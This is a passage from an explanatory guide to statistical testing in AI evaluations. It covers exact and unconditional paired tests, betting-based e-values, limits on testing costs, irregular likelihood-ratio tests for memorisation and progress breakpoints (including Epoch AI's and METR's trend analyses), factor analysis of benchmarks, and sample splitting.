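*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) used the one-sided version to check whether more efficient ways of running a model had made it less accurate. In one case, storing some of the model's intermediate values at lower precision reduced its accuracy by 0.79 percentage points across several benchmarks, with a p-value of 0.00002. Since tasks on which the two versions agree don't enter the calculation, Kübler and colleagues recommend dropping tasks that are unlikely to separate them. They cut the MMLU-Pro benchmark by almost half while keeping most of the tasks on which the versions differed.

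The p-value doesn't measure the size of the difference. Twelve wins out of 16 gives a p-value of 0.038 whether the evaluation had 50 tasks or 5,000, but A's lead is 16 percentage points in the smaller evaluation and 0.16 percentage points in the larger one.

### Taking the worst case

Conditioning makes the test conservative when disagreements are few. With only four, the one-sided p-value is at least 1/16, even if all four favor the same model, so the test can't reject at 5%. The exact *unconditional* test instead considers every result that N tasks could produce. For each value of d, it calculates the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one, then takes the largest of these probabilities as the p-value.

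*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compares the options on 9,595 combinations of sample size (10 to 100 pairs), success rate and association between the paired outcomes. It calculates the error rates by enumerating every possible result, so they contain no simulation noise. The tests are two-sided with a nominal level of 5%, and the last column is an average over 15 settings.

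| Test | Average false positive rate | Highest false positive rate | Guaranteed limit? | Pairs for 80% power at a 25-point difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact conditional (McNemar) | 2.01% | 3.67% | Yes | 49 |
| Exact unconditional | 3.73% | 4.95% | Yes | 43 |
| Mid-p | 3.49% | 4.95% | No | 43 |
| Large-sample McNemar | 4.30% | 5.37% | No | 42 |

The mid-p test's false positive rate never exceeded 5% here, although some of Arawjo's simulated rates did. Fagerland and colleagues included only paired outcomes that were unrelated or positively related, which limits disagreements to half the pairs. With exactly eight disagreements, the mid-p test rejects when either system wins at least seven, which happens 7.0% of the time if the systems are equally accurate.

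An evaluator who needs a guarantee can therefore use the exact unconditional test without giving up the power of mid-p. Using it instead of the conditional test can change the conclusion at the 5% level. In a medical study of 21 children, seven changed in one direction and one in the other, which gave a p-value of 0.070 with the conditional test and 0.035 with the unconditional one. The evaluator has to choose between the tests before seeing the data.

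The worst case also depends on how the evaluator words the null hypothesis. *Randomization Inference for Matched Pairs with Binary Outcomes* (Wilson, 2026) gives an example with 1,000 pairs, where one member of each pair receives a treatment at random. In 70 pairs only the treated member succeeds, in 30 only the untreated member does, in 100 both do, and in 800 neither does. If the null hypothesis is that the treatment changed nobody's outcome, the p-value is the probability of 70 or more heads in 100 fair coin flips, about 0.00004.

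A weaker null hypothesis is that, among treated people, the treatment caused no more successes than it prevented. Many patterns of individual effects satisfy this hypothesis, and the evaluator can reject it only by rejecting all of them. Wilson proves which pattern is hardest to reject. In this example, it is the one where the treatment causes 100 successes and prevents 100 others. The comparison then becomes 170 heads in 300 flips, and the p-value rises to 0.012. In a trial of AI assistance, the weaker hypothesis is usually the relevant one, because it is quite plausible that the assistance helps some people succeed and misleads others.

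### Why extra runs can break an exact test

McNemar's test assumes one run per system per task. With several runs, evaluators usually average the scores on each task and test whether the mean difference is zero. The *sign-flip test*, a common choice, takes the difference between the systems on each task, tries every combination of plus and minus signs, and reports the share of combinations whose total is at least as large as the observed total.

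The sign-flip test is exact if each difference is as likely to be +x as −x, for every x. With one run each, a difference can only be −1, 0 or 1, so a mean of zero implies this symmetry, and the test is the same as the exact McNemar test. With two runs each, a difference can also be −½ or ½, and a mean of zero no longer implies symmetry.

For example, suppose systems A and B both succeed on 5% of runs. B always passes one task in 20 and always fails the rest. A always fails the tasks that B can do, and passes one run in 19 on the others. If each system attempts each task once, A and B each win 5% of tasks, and the test is exact.

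Now suppose each system makes ten runs on each of 20 randomly drawn tasks. With this many runs, A's rare successes give it a small lead on many tasks, while B still has a large lead on very few. There is a 36% chance that the sample contains none of the tasks that B can do. Every nonzero difference then favours A, and five such differences give a p-value of 1/32. The test gives a significant result in favour of A about 35% of the time, although the two systems are equally good.

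Reshuffling the data differently wouldn't fix this. In *Limitations of randomization tests in finite samples*, Dutz and Zhang (2026) studied all tests that compare the data with transformed versions of themselves. When scores have finitely many possible values, such a test can be exact only if there are two sets of scores that aren't reorderings of each other but are equally probable under every distribution in the null hypothesis. They prove that the null hypothesis "the mean is zero" fails this condition when there are five or more possible values, which happens with just two runs per system. The sign-flip test's false positive rate is guaranteed to approach 5% only as the number of tasks grows.

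Permutation tests have the same weakness when two systems attempt different tasks. These tests shuffle the labels "A" and "B" among the scores, and they are exact if the scores are *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling them doesn't change their joint distribution. Scores can have equal averages without being exchangeable. As an extreme example, suppose B gets half credit on each of its 95 tasks, and A gets full credit or nothing, with equal probability, on each of its 5 tasks. A nominal 5% test rejects the null hypothesis in favor of A whenever A succeeds on at least four of its five tasks, which happens 18.8% of the time.

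### Fixed tasks of unequal difficulty

Binomial tests assume that every run has the same probability of success. This holds if each run uses a new task drawn at random from a population, but many evaluations use a fixed list in which some tasks are much harder than others. Let the success rates on n tasks be p₁, …, pₙ, with average p̄, and suppose the system attempts each task once, independently. The claim is about p̄, and the individual rates are n nuisance parameters.

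The zero-success test is still valid. The probability that every run fails is (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). By the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, the geometric mean of nonnegative numbers is at most their ordinary average, so

[(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)]^(1/n) ≤ [(1 − p₁) + … + (1 − pₙ)] / n = 1 − p̄.

Raising both sides to the power n shows that the probability of no successes is at most (1 − p̄)ⁿ, its value when all tasks are equally difficult, so 20 failures still rule out an average success rate of 13.9% or more. If half the tasks were impossible and the others had a success rate of 27.8%, the probability of 20 failures would be 3.8% instead of 5%.

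Hoeffding (1956), in *On the Distribution of the Number of Successes in Independent Trials*, proved a much more general result. For a given average, the number of successes is most spread out when all the rates are equal. Tang and Tang (2019), in *The Poisson binomial distribution*, state the part that matters for tests. Let S be the number of successes with unequal rates, and let B be a binomial count with n runs and success rate p̄. Then

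- P(S ≤ k) ≤ P(B ≤ k) if k ≤ np̄ − 1;
- P(S ≥ c) ≤ P(B ≥ c) if c ≥ np̄ + 1.

The binomial test is therefore valid for the average over a fixed list, provided its cutoff is at least one success away from the number expected at the threshold. The earlier cutoff of 15 successes in 20 meets this condition because the expected number is 10. The plans that allow one or two successes when ruling out a 1% rate also meet it.

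The theorem also applies to the earlier coin-flip calculation for Claude Sonnet 4.6. If the runs are independent, the p-value of 24% is valid for a claim about those 45 tasks, but it is very conservative if most of them are tasks the model either always solves or never solves.

The condition on the cutoff is necessary. For example, if two tasks have an average success rate of 50%, the chance of at least one success is 75% when their rates are equal, but 100% when one rate is 100% and the other is 0%. The condition can matter for rare capabilities, where an evaluator may want to reject "the average rate is at most p₀" after a single success. The binomial p-value is then 1 − (1 − p₀)ⁿ, which is slightly too small if only one of the n tasks has a nonzero success rate. The evaluator can always safely use np₀ instead.

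These results require independent runs and a claim about the listed tasks. They don't cover repeated runs on a *sample* of tasks.

### Scores between 0 and 1

Partial credit, rubric scores and averages over runs can take many values between 0 and 1, so the binomial distribution no longer applies. The usual t-test estimates the variance from the data, and that estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose a system scores 0.51 on 98% of tasks and 0 on the rest, for a mean of 0.4998. On 20 random tasks, it has a 67% chance of scoring 0.51 every time. When that happens, the estimated standard error is zero and the test rejects the true null hypothesis that the mean is at most 0.5, so the false positive rate is about 67%.

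Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, describe a test that keeps its error rate for every distribution on this range. The evaluator starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets, before each score, that it will exceed the hypothesised mean m. After scores X₁, …, Xₙ, the capital is

K = [1 + λ₁(X₁ − m)] × … × [1 + λₙ(Xₙ − m)].

The number λᵢ sets the size of the bet. It can depend on earlier scores but not on Xᵢ. For this one-sided test, it lies between 0 and 1/m, so the capital can't become negative. If the true mean is m or less, each factor has an expected value of at most 1, given the earlier scores, so the expected value of K is also at most 1. A nonnegative statistic with this property is called an *e-value*.

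If K had more than a 5% chance of reaching 20, its expected value would be above 1. Rejecting when K is at least 1/α therefore keeps the false positive rate at or below α. In the example with scores of 0.51, even the largest allowed bet turns one unit into only 1.02²⁰ = 1.49, well below the cutoff of 20. Universal inference, covered in later sections, sets its cutoff the same way.

The betting test is weaker than an exact test on pass/fail scores. With m = 0.5 and λ = 1, each success multiplies the capital by 1.5 and each failure halves it. Fifteen successes in 20 give a capital of 1.5¹⁵ × 0.5⁵ = 13.7, so the betting test doesn't reject at 5%, although the exact p-value is 0.021. With sixteen successes, the capital is 41 and the betting test rejects.

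Betting works better when scores vary little. Suppose a system scores 0.8 on each of ten tasks, and the evaluator fixed λ at 1.5 in advance. The capital is 1.45¹⁰ ≈ 41, enough to reject a mean of 0.5 or less. *Hoeffding's inequality*, an older bound for averages of bounded scores, gives a one-sided 95% lower limit of 0.8 − √(ln 20/20) ≈ 0.41, which doesn't exclude 0.5. The inequality has to allow for the largest variance that scores between 0 and 1 could have. According to *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023), Hoeffding's interval is a special case of the betting framework.

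The same approach can compare two systems, A and B, with several runs per task. If D is A's average score on a task minus B's, the evaluator multiplies the capital by 1 + ηD, with η between 0 and 1. This keeps the 5% limit in the ten-run example, where the sign-flip test did not, but it needs more tasks. If A leads by 0.1 on every task and η is 0.9, the capital first passes 20 after 35 tasks. With fewer tasks, the evaluator can't rule out that B occasionally wins a task by a wide margin.

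Waudby-Smith and Ramdas assume that each score has the same expected value, given the earlier ones. A fixed list of tasks of unequal difficulty violates this assumption. If the scores are independent and the bet stays the same, the expected capital is still at most 1, again by the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means. That argument doesn't cover changing the bet or stopping partway through. For example, if half the tasks are trivial, half are impossible, and the evaluator starts with the trivial ones, the capital passes 20 after eight successes with λ = 1. The evaluator could then reject the true hypothesis that the average is 0.5.

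### Costs and completion times

The betting test relies on the scores having a known upper limit. Costs and completion times may not have one, and then no useful test can show that the average is low. Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, proved the general result for families of distributions in which every mean is finite, every real number is the mean of some member, and any mixture of two members is also a member. For such a family, a level-α test of a hypothesis about the mean can't have power above α against any alternative, so it does no better than ignoring the data and rejecting at random with probability α.

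Costs can't be negative, so they don't fit these conditions exactly, but the argument still works in one direction. Suppose a system costs $0.10 on every run, and the evaluator wants to show that its mean cost is below $1. A second system costs $0.10 on 99.99% of runs and $10,000 on the rest, for a mean of $1.10. In 100 runs, the two look identical 99% of the time, so any test that usually certifies the cheap system will usually certify the expensive one too. Making the expensive runs rarer and costlier brings the two systems' chances of being certified as close together as we like, so the test's power to certify the cheap system can't exceed its level.

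Collecting data until the answer seems clear doesn't help, because the theorem also covers sequential sampling, as Chen (2023) explains in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*. However, a test can show that a mean cost is *high*. If the mean is at most $1, a single run costs $20 or more with probability at most 5%, since otherwise those runs alone would push the mean above $1.

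The evaluator can stop each run at a spending or time limit and make a claim about the mean cost or time under that limit. A higher limit requires more runs. If every run costs $0.10, the betting test needs 32 runs to show that the mean is below $1 with a $10 limit, and about 330 with a $100 limit. The evaluator can instead change the claim to "at least 90% of runs cost less than $1", which turns each run into a pass or a fail.

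### Claims about every kind of task

Some capability claims cover many types of task, such as "the system is reliable in every language we support". The null hypothesis is then that the system falls short on at least one type, without specifying which. An evaluator can run a separate exact test for each type and make the claim only if every test rejects. As with the ten dangerous capabilities earlier, this needs no correction for multiple tests, but it does need a lot of data. Showing a success rate above 90% takes at least 29 straight successes for each type, or 1,450 runs for 50 types. A system with a true success rate of 99% on every type would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing all 1,450 runs, so a realistic plan would have to allow some failures and use even more runs.

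Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, study how many runs an evaluator needs to estimate a system's average score in each of m environments to within ε. If the environments have nothing in common, the number of runs must grow in proportion to m/ε². If they overlap, the evaluator can use one set of tasks for all of them by reweighting each result according to how common that task is in each environment.

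The required number of runs is then at most proportional to

(1 + V) × log(m/δ) / ε²,

where δ is the allowed probability of missing the target accuracy. V, the *χ²-radius*, measures how far the environments are from the best shared sampling distribution. If each environment draws evenly from its own half of a common pool of tasks, V is at most 1 however many environments there are. If no two environments share any tasks, V is m − 1 and most of the saving disappears.

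Claims that a system *always* follows a rule are much harder to support. Wu and colleagues consider an evaluator who can only submit inputs and see whether the system handles them correctly. They compare a perfect system with one that fails on a block of consecutive inputs at a random location. For example, a system that adds two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs. If the faulty system gets 4.6 billion consecutive inputs wrong, a billion tests will miss the block at least three-quarters of the time.

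A billion correct answers on randomly drawn inputs would still rule out an average error rate above about three in a billion. But they couldn't show that the total number of errors across all possible inputs is zero, or even below a few billion.

The proof applies to Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates, and holds even when the evaluator runs far more tests than the circuit has gates. Wu and colleagues expect similar limits for neural networks but don't prove them. The argument gives no evidence that trained models' errors actually fall in such blocks, only that testing from the outside can't rule it out.

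Knowing more about how the system works can change the answer. Suppose the evaluator knows that a system computes some *parity function*, which indicates whether an odd number of chosen input bits are 1. Two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so a system that computes the wrong one has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 random tests.

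## Why do some capability claims defeat the standard likelihood-ratio test?

A binomial test checks a single success rate, so it can't settle claims such as "progress has sped up" or "the system memorised some of these items". To test such claims, statisticians usually fit two models to the data, a simple one in which the claim is false and a richer one in which it may be true, and check whether the richer model fits better by more than chance would explain.

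The *likelihood* of a model is the probability it gives to the observed data. The *likelihood-ratio statistic* is

λ = 2 × (log-likelihood of the best-fitting richer model − log-likelihood of the best-fitting simple model).

For 15 successes in 20 runs, the best-fitting success rate is 75%. If the simple model fixes the rate at 50%, the likelihood-ratio statistic is λ = 2 × [15 ln(0.75/0.5) + 5 ln(0.25/0.5)] = 5.23.

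Samuel Wilks proved in 1938 that, when the simple model is true and the sample is large, λ approximately follows a *chi-squared distribution* with m degrees of freedom. This is the distribution of a sum of m squared standard normal variables, and m is the number of parameters that the null hypothesis fixes. The 5% cut-off is 3.84 for one parameter and 5.99 for two. The coin example therefore rejects a rate of 50%, with an approximate two-sided p-value of 0.022. (The exact one is 0.041, since 20 runs is not a large sample.)

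The theorem works because a log-likelihood usually looks like a parabola near its peak. If the estimate lands Z standard errors from the true value, then twice the drop in log-likelihood between them is about Z², and Z is approximately standard normal. This argument needs several *regularity conditions*:

- Different parameter values must give different distributions, so that the data can tell them apart.
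- The likelihood must change smoothly with the parameters.
- The data must carry information about every parameter, so that a small change in any of them alters the distribution.
- The true value must have room on both sides and not sit at the edge of its allowed range.

*Universal Inference* (Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan, 2020) lists versions of the first three conditions and notes that no general method existed for models that violate them. A null hypothesis is *irregular* if Wilks's theorem does not hold under it, and several common claims about AI systems have irregular null hypotheses.

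### "The success rate varies between sessions"

An evaluator might suspect that a system does better in some sessions than in others, perhaps because the developer changes the software behind it. Let V be the variance of the success rate between sessions. The null hypothesis is V = 0, which is at the edge of its possible range because a variance can't be negative.

The correct cut-off follows from a short argument. Imagine for a moment that the estimate of V could go below zero. With many sessions and a true V of zero, it would be about Z standard errors from zero, with Z equally likely to be positive or negative. When Z is positive, the richer model fits better and λ is about Z². When Z is negative, the best allowed estimate is V = 0, both models fit equally well, and λ is 0. For any positive cut-off c,

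P(λ > c) = P(Z > √c) = ½ × P(χ²₁ > c),

where χ²₁ is a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom. Setting this to 5% gives √c = 1.645 and c = 2.71. The standard cut-off of 3.84 has a false positive rate of only 2.5%, so it rejects too rarely.

A statistic of 3.2 is significant with the correct cut-off of 2.71 (p = 0.037) but not with the standard cut-off of 3.84 (p = 0.074). If the true V puts the average of Z at 2, the power is 64% with the correct cut-off and 52% with the standard one. This loss of power matters most when an evaluator uses the test to justify ignoring differences between sessions, because missing a real difference then makes later error bars too narrow.

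Testing two variances at once, say between tasks and between sessions, changes the mixture. If the two estimates are independent, λ is zero a quarter of the time, follows χ²₁ half the time and follows χ²₂ a quarter of the time. The 5% cut-off is then 4.23, and the standard cut-off of 5.99 gives a false positive rate of 2%.

The half-and-half rule is accurate only with many sessions. In an idealised case with 10 sessions, normally distributed session averages and a known amount of noise in each, the estimate of V is zero 65% of the time instead of 50%. The false positive rate is 2.3% with the 2.71 cut-off and 1.1% with 3.84.

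A bootstrap can fix this if it simulates the null hypothesis. The evaluator generates many artificial data sets in which every session has the same success rate, fits both models to each, and compares the real λ with the simulated ones. Pass/fail scores also allow an exact test, which uses the conditioning trick from earlier. If all runs are independent and share one success rate, every way of distributing the observed passes among them is equally likely, so the evaluator can shuffle the results across sessions and recompute λ each time.

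The ordinary bootstrap doesn't work because it resamples the observed sessions, so its samples reproduce whatever differences those sessions happened to show. When Z is positive, the top 5% of resampled statistics start at about (Z + 1.645)², which is always above Z², so an evaluator who uses that as the cut-off never rejects. Shi and Drton (2024), in *On universal inference in Gaussian mixture models*, give the same warning about irregular models in general.

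No method helps if each session has only one pass/fail run, because an equal mix of sessions with 40% and 80% success rates then produces the same data as sessions that all have a 60% rate.

### "The system memorised some of the items"

Suppose the evaluator scores each benchmark item by how much better the system does on the published wording than on a fresh paraphrase, scaled so that ordinary items follow a standard normal distribution. If the system memorised a share w of the items, and memorisation raises the score by t on average, the scores follow a *mixture*:

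(1 − w) × Normal(0, 1) + w × Normal(t, 1).

The null hypothesis, that there is only one population, is true if either w or t is zero, whatever the value of the other. Infinitely many parameter values therefore describe the same distribution, and when w is zero the data contain no information about t. The number of degrees of freedom is also unclear. Setting w to zero fixes one parameter, which suggests one degree of freedom and a cut-off of 3.84, but it also makes t meaningless, which suggests two degrees of freedom and a cut-off of 5.99.

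Shi and Drton review statisticians' first attempts to settle this by simulation. John Wolfe abandoned Wilks's approximation for mixtures around 1970. In 1988, Thode, Finch and Mendell tested a single normal population against a mixture of two with a shared but unknown variance, and found that λ was distributed approximately as χ²₂ for samples below 1,000. The 3.84 cut-off would then have a false positive rate of about 15%, rather than the intended 5%. A cut-off of 5.99 would give roughly the intended rate.

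In the mixture above, with no limit on t, λ doesn't converge to any distribution as the number of items n grows. John Hartigan conjectured in 1985 that it grows without limit, at the rate log log n, and others later proved it. Each possible value of t is another way for the richer model to fit an accidental cluster of scores, and a larger sample can contain more such clusters. Any fixed cut-off will therefore reject a true null hypothesis almost every time once n is large enough.

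But log log n grows very slowly. It is 1.5 for 100 items and 2.6 for a million, and it doesn't reach 5.99 until n is about 10¹⁷³. The practical problem for evaluators is that no theorem gives the right cut-off for the sample sizes they have.

The problem is worse if the two populations can have different variances, because centring the second population on a single item and shrinking its variance towards zero drives the likelihood to infinity. Software avoids this by imposing a minimum variance, but the choice of minimum affects the test. In simulations by Feng and McCulloch (1994), which Shi and Drton describe, the distribution of λ fell between χ²₄ and χ²₅ with a minimum of 10⁻⁶ and between χ²₅ and χ²₆ with a minimum of 10⁻¹⁰. The 5% cut-offs for these distributions range from 9.5 to 12.6, so a setting few readers would notice could decide whether the result is significant.

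Simulation repairs the cut-off quite well here. When ordinary items follow a known distribution, the evaluator can generate 999 artificial sets of scores from it, compute λ for each, and reject if the real λ is among the 50 largest of the 1,000. The false positive rate is then exactly 5% at any sample size. The fitting procedure has to be the same every time, because mixture software often stops at a fit that isn't the best one. (Wasserman and colleagues also cover mixtures with their split likelihood-ratio test, the subject of the next section.)

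But the simulation assumes that ordinary scores are normal. If they are skewed, two normal curves will fit them better than one even when the system has memorised nothing, and the bootstrap will repeat the mistake because it simulates from the wrong null hypothesis. Scores on items written after the system's training would be a better guide to the shape of ordinary scores.

Plain pass/fail results are even less informative. As with sessions, one run per item can't show that success rates differ, and at least three runs are needed to determine the memorised share and both groups' success rates. Even then, rejecting the null hypothesis shows only that items differ, because easy and memorised items can produce the same pattern of passes.

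### "Progress has sped up"

A common way to test this claim is to plot capability scores against release dates and compare how well the data are fitted by one straight line and by two lines that join at a *breakpoint*. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a LessWrong post, described such a comparison, and a commenter objected that an extra parameter always improves the fit. This is true, so the two lines count as better only if they improve the fit by more than a set cut-off.

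The cut-off is hard to choose. If there was no speed-up, the date of the speed-up doesn't exist, so the data can't contain information about it. Statisticians call this the *Davies problem*, after Robert Davies, who studied it in papers from 1977 and 1987. For any single date fixed in advance, λ follows χ²₁ in large samples. But an evaluator who searches for the date that fits best gets the largest of many such statistics, which tends to be bigger than the statistic for a date fixed in advance.

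Neighbouring dates give nearly the same fit, so a search over 5,000 dates is much less than 5,000 separate tests. Davies's method takes this into account. It gives the bound

P(largest λ > c) ≤ P(χ²₁ > c) + (L/π) × e^(−c/2),

where L measures how much the test changes as the date moves across the search range. (Each fit corresponds to a direction, the cosine of the angle between two directions is the correlation between their tests, and L is the total angle.) With a single date, L is zero and the formula returns the standard test. For a long, evenly spaced series and a search over the middle 80% of dates, L is √3 × ln 9 = 3.8. The standard cut-off of 3.84 then rejects a true null hypothesis roughly one time in five, and at most 23% of the time. Keeping the rate at 5% requires a cut-off of about 6.8.

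In 1993, Donald Andrews published tables, corrected in 2003, for a related problem in which coefficients jump at an unknown date, such as when an average moves to a new level. For a search over the middle 70% of the data, the 5% cut-off is 8.68 for one coefficient and 11.72 for two. These are higher than 6.8 because a model with a jump can fit chance patterns more freely than one with a bend. The tables assume large samples and no time trend, so they are only a rough guide for capability charts.

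#### Epoch AI's 2024 breakpoint

The research group Epoch AI has published a real case in enough detail to check. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. It analyzes the 17 models that set a new ECI record between December 2021 and December 2025. It tried 5,000 candidate dates for the change in slope and kept the one with the best fit, April 8, 2024, so the date came from the data. The slope was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it.

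Epoch AI judged the two-line model by AIC and BIC, measures of fit that penalise extra parameters. The two-line model has two more parameters than the single line, so AIC favours it when λ is above 4, and BIC when λ is above 2 ln 17 = 5.7. Neither threshold accounts for the search for the best breakpoint. When the true trend is a single straight line with independent normal noise, AIC could wrongly favour a breakpoint up to 33% of the time and BIC up to 17%, according to a small-sample version of Davies's bound for these 17 release dates.

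The published AIC values, 48.8 and 43.6, imply that λ is 5.2 + 4 = 9.2. If April 2024 had been fixed in advance, the p-value would be 0.007. Allowing for the search raises it to about 0.04.

| Test | 5% cut-off for λ |
|---|---|
| Bend at a date fixed in advance, long series | 3.84 |
| Bend at a date fixed in advance, Epoch AI's 17 models | 4.8 |
| Bend at the best date, long evenly spaced series | 6.8 |
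| Bend at the best date, Epoch AI's 17 models | 8.7 |
| Jump in one coefficient at the best date, long series (Andrews) | 8.68 |

The evidence for a speed-up therefore barely survives the correction. Epoch AI also resampled the 17 points 2,000 times and found that the two-line model had the better AIC in 90% of the samples and the better BIC in about 80%. This support is weaker than it sounds because resampling preserves any accidental bend in the original data, so the percentages would also be high if the bend were a fluke.

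To repair this, the evaluator would simulate straight-line progress at the real release dates and repeat the whole search for each simulated series. The test is exact if the noise is independent and normal with equal variance. Those assumptions are doubtful here. The uncertainty range is 82 to 110 for Gopher, the earliest of the 17 models, and 152 to 158 for Gemini 3 Pro. The points are also record scores, which tend to have benefited from luck. A better simulation would give each model its own noise level, generate scores for all 149 models in the data set, and then pick out the records.

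#### Later tests of a change of pace

A second analysis, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), compared eight growth curves on four measures by how well each curve predicted later models. For the three measures that showed a speed-up, the best fit used separate trends for reasoning models (which generate long chains of working before answering) and other models, with no breakpoint date. This avoids searching for a date, though people knew about the 2024 speed-up before anyone proposed the split. The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no speed-up, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Epoch AI describes its check on the rankings as approximate and not a formal test.

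Several smoothly accelerating curves also did well, so rejecting a straight line doesn't show that anything changed suddenly. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* makes a similar point about the *time horizon*. The evaluation group METR defines this as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Four growth curves fit the time-horizon data about equally well but give very different forecasts.

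The measurement scale also matters. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A straight line on the usual logarithmic chart therefore doesn't represent steady progress in ability. Correcting for this probably strengthens the claim that progress sped up in late 2024, because the leading models were moving through the easy 2-to-30-minute range in 2023 and 2024, just before the speed-up.

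METR's most striking result concerns *pretraining loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on the company's own code (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Two days later, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*) fitted two joined lines to 13 of these losses. In their fit, the loss fell by 0.022 a year before a breakpoint in February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast.

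The description of their chart gives the breakpoint, February 2026, but no rule for choosing it. The date probably came from the loss data, since it isn't an obvious choice otherwise. If so, the cut-off for λ should be nearly 10, assuming evenly spaced models and a search over the middle 80% of dates. With a sevenfold change in slope, λ may well exceed that, but we can't tell from the slope ratio alone because λ also depends on how closely the points follow the lines.

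Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports two concerns about the measurements. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens with GPT-4o, and the set of held-out code is small. The tokenization change could distort the early slope, and therefore the ratio, but it came too soon to create a bend in 2026. The small data set is harder to dismiss because all the models were scored on the same code. A quirk of that code could affect several of the newest models together, and a test that assumes independent errors would count it several times.

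METR also estimated, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Different analyses of the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The range across analyses extends well below the interval, so the interval understates the uncertainty. It would understate the uncertainty further if someone chose October 2025 because growth picked up then.

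Pooling scores from different developers can also create or hide a breakpoint. The blog thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* argues that the 2024 speed-up in the ECI reflected a speed-up at OpenAI, and that Anthropic had a similar one in late 2025. The leading score follows whichever company is ahead, so its trend can change when another company takes the lead. Testing each developer separately would avoid this problem, but each series would have fewer points, and the evaluator would have to correct for running several tests.

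### "The benchmarks measure more than one ability"

An index such as the ECI summarises each system with one number, and Epoch AI says it is confident that the index tracks a single underlying factor. *Factor analysis* can test such an assumption. In its simplest form, a system's score on benchmark j is

aⱼ × (first ability) + bⱼ × (second ability) + noise,

where the *loadings* aⱼ and bⱼ measure how strongly the benchmark depends on each ability. The null hypothesis is that one ability is enough.

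This breaks the regularity conditions in two ways. The second ability affects the correlations between benchmarks only through products such as b₁b₂, so when all the b's are zero, a small change in any one of them leaves every correlation unchanged and the data carry no information about it. And if only one benchmark depends on the second ability, the ability's effect is indistinguishable from extra noise on that benchmark, so different parameter values give the same distribution.

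As a simplified case, suppose the noise on each benchmark is known, there are many independent systems, and the evaluator tests for one shared ability against none. With 10 benchmarks there are 10 loadings, so Wilks's theorem gives a cut-off of 18.3 for a 5% false positive rate. The actual rate is about 20%, because fitting the model selects the pattern of loadings that best matches the accidental correlations. With two benchmarks, the standard cut-off of 5.99 gives a rate of 3.5%, because there is less room to match accidental correlations and the edge effect from the session example, which lowers the rate, is stronger. A capability index uses many benchmarks, so the usual error is finding too many abilities.

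The evaluator can avoid the irregularity by testing the one-ability model against a model that allows any pattern of correlations, instead of against the two-ability model. Six benchmarks have 21 variances and covariances, and the one-ability model has 12 parameters (six loadings and six noise variances), which leaves 9 degrees of freedom and a cut-off of 16.9. Wilks's theorem applies if the benchmarks clearly share the first ability. Rejection then means that one ability isn't enough, but it doesn't show that two are.

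Simulating from the fitted one-ability model can also give a suitable cut-off for the original comparison, and it helps when there are few systems. As with the other claims, resampling the real systems doesn't create data that satisfy the null hypothesis, because the resampled data keep any accidental second factor.

Neither bootstrap can fix a misleading data set. Successive models from one company share training data and methods, so 50 such models may provide much less information than 50 independent systems. Benchmark scores also have floors and ceilings. If every recent model scores close to 100% on an easy benchmark while scores on a hard one are still rising, the bend in the relationship between the two can look like a second ability even if there is only one. Item response models, which Epoch AI used for two of the measures in its 2026 analysis, account for this by letting the chance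 of success level off near 0% and 100%.

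## How does splitting the data produce a valid test?

Searching for the best breakpoint date raised the cut-off for detecting a speed-up because the same scores were used to choose the date and to test it. An evaluator can avoid the higher cut-off by choosing the date from some of the models and testing it on the others. If the models' errors are independent, the second group's scores had no influence on the date, so the evaluator can treat the date as fixed in advance. Splitting also works for choosing prompts, thresholds and subgroups of tasks. With one further step, it gives a valid test for null hypotheses whose correct cut-off is unknown.

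### Choosing on one part and testing on the other

Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts, each with a true success rate of exactly 50%, and hopes to show that the best one exceeds 50%. If the evaluator tests each prompt at the 5% level on its own independent data, the probability of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64.

The exact binomial test does somewhat better because it is conservative. With 20 runs per prompt and the earlier cut-off of 15 successes, each test has a false positive rate of 2.1%, but the chance of at least one false positive is still 34%. The best of the 20 prompts averages 14.1 successes, which looks like a success rate of 71%. (If all the prompts share the same tasks, their scores tend to rise and fall together. That lowers these figures, but usually not enough to bring the error rate back to 5%.)

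To fix this, the evaluator divides the data into a part for choosing, D₁, and a part for testing, D₀. The evaluator picks a prompt using D₁ alone and tests only that prompt on D₀. If no prompt really exceeds 50%, then

P(false positive) = Σⱼ P(D₁ leads to prompt j) × P(the test of prompt j rejects on D₀) ≤ Σⱼ P(D₁ leads to prompt j) × α = α.

We can multiply the two probabilities because D₁ and D₀ are independent. In the example, the chosen prompt averages 10 successes in 20 fresh runs and reaches 15 2.1% of the time, no matter how well it did on D₁.

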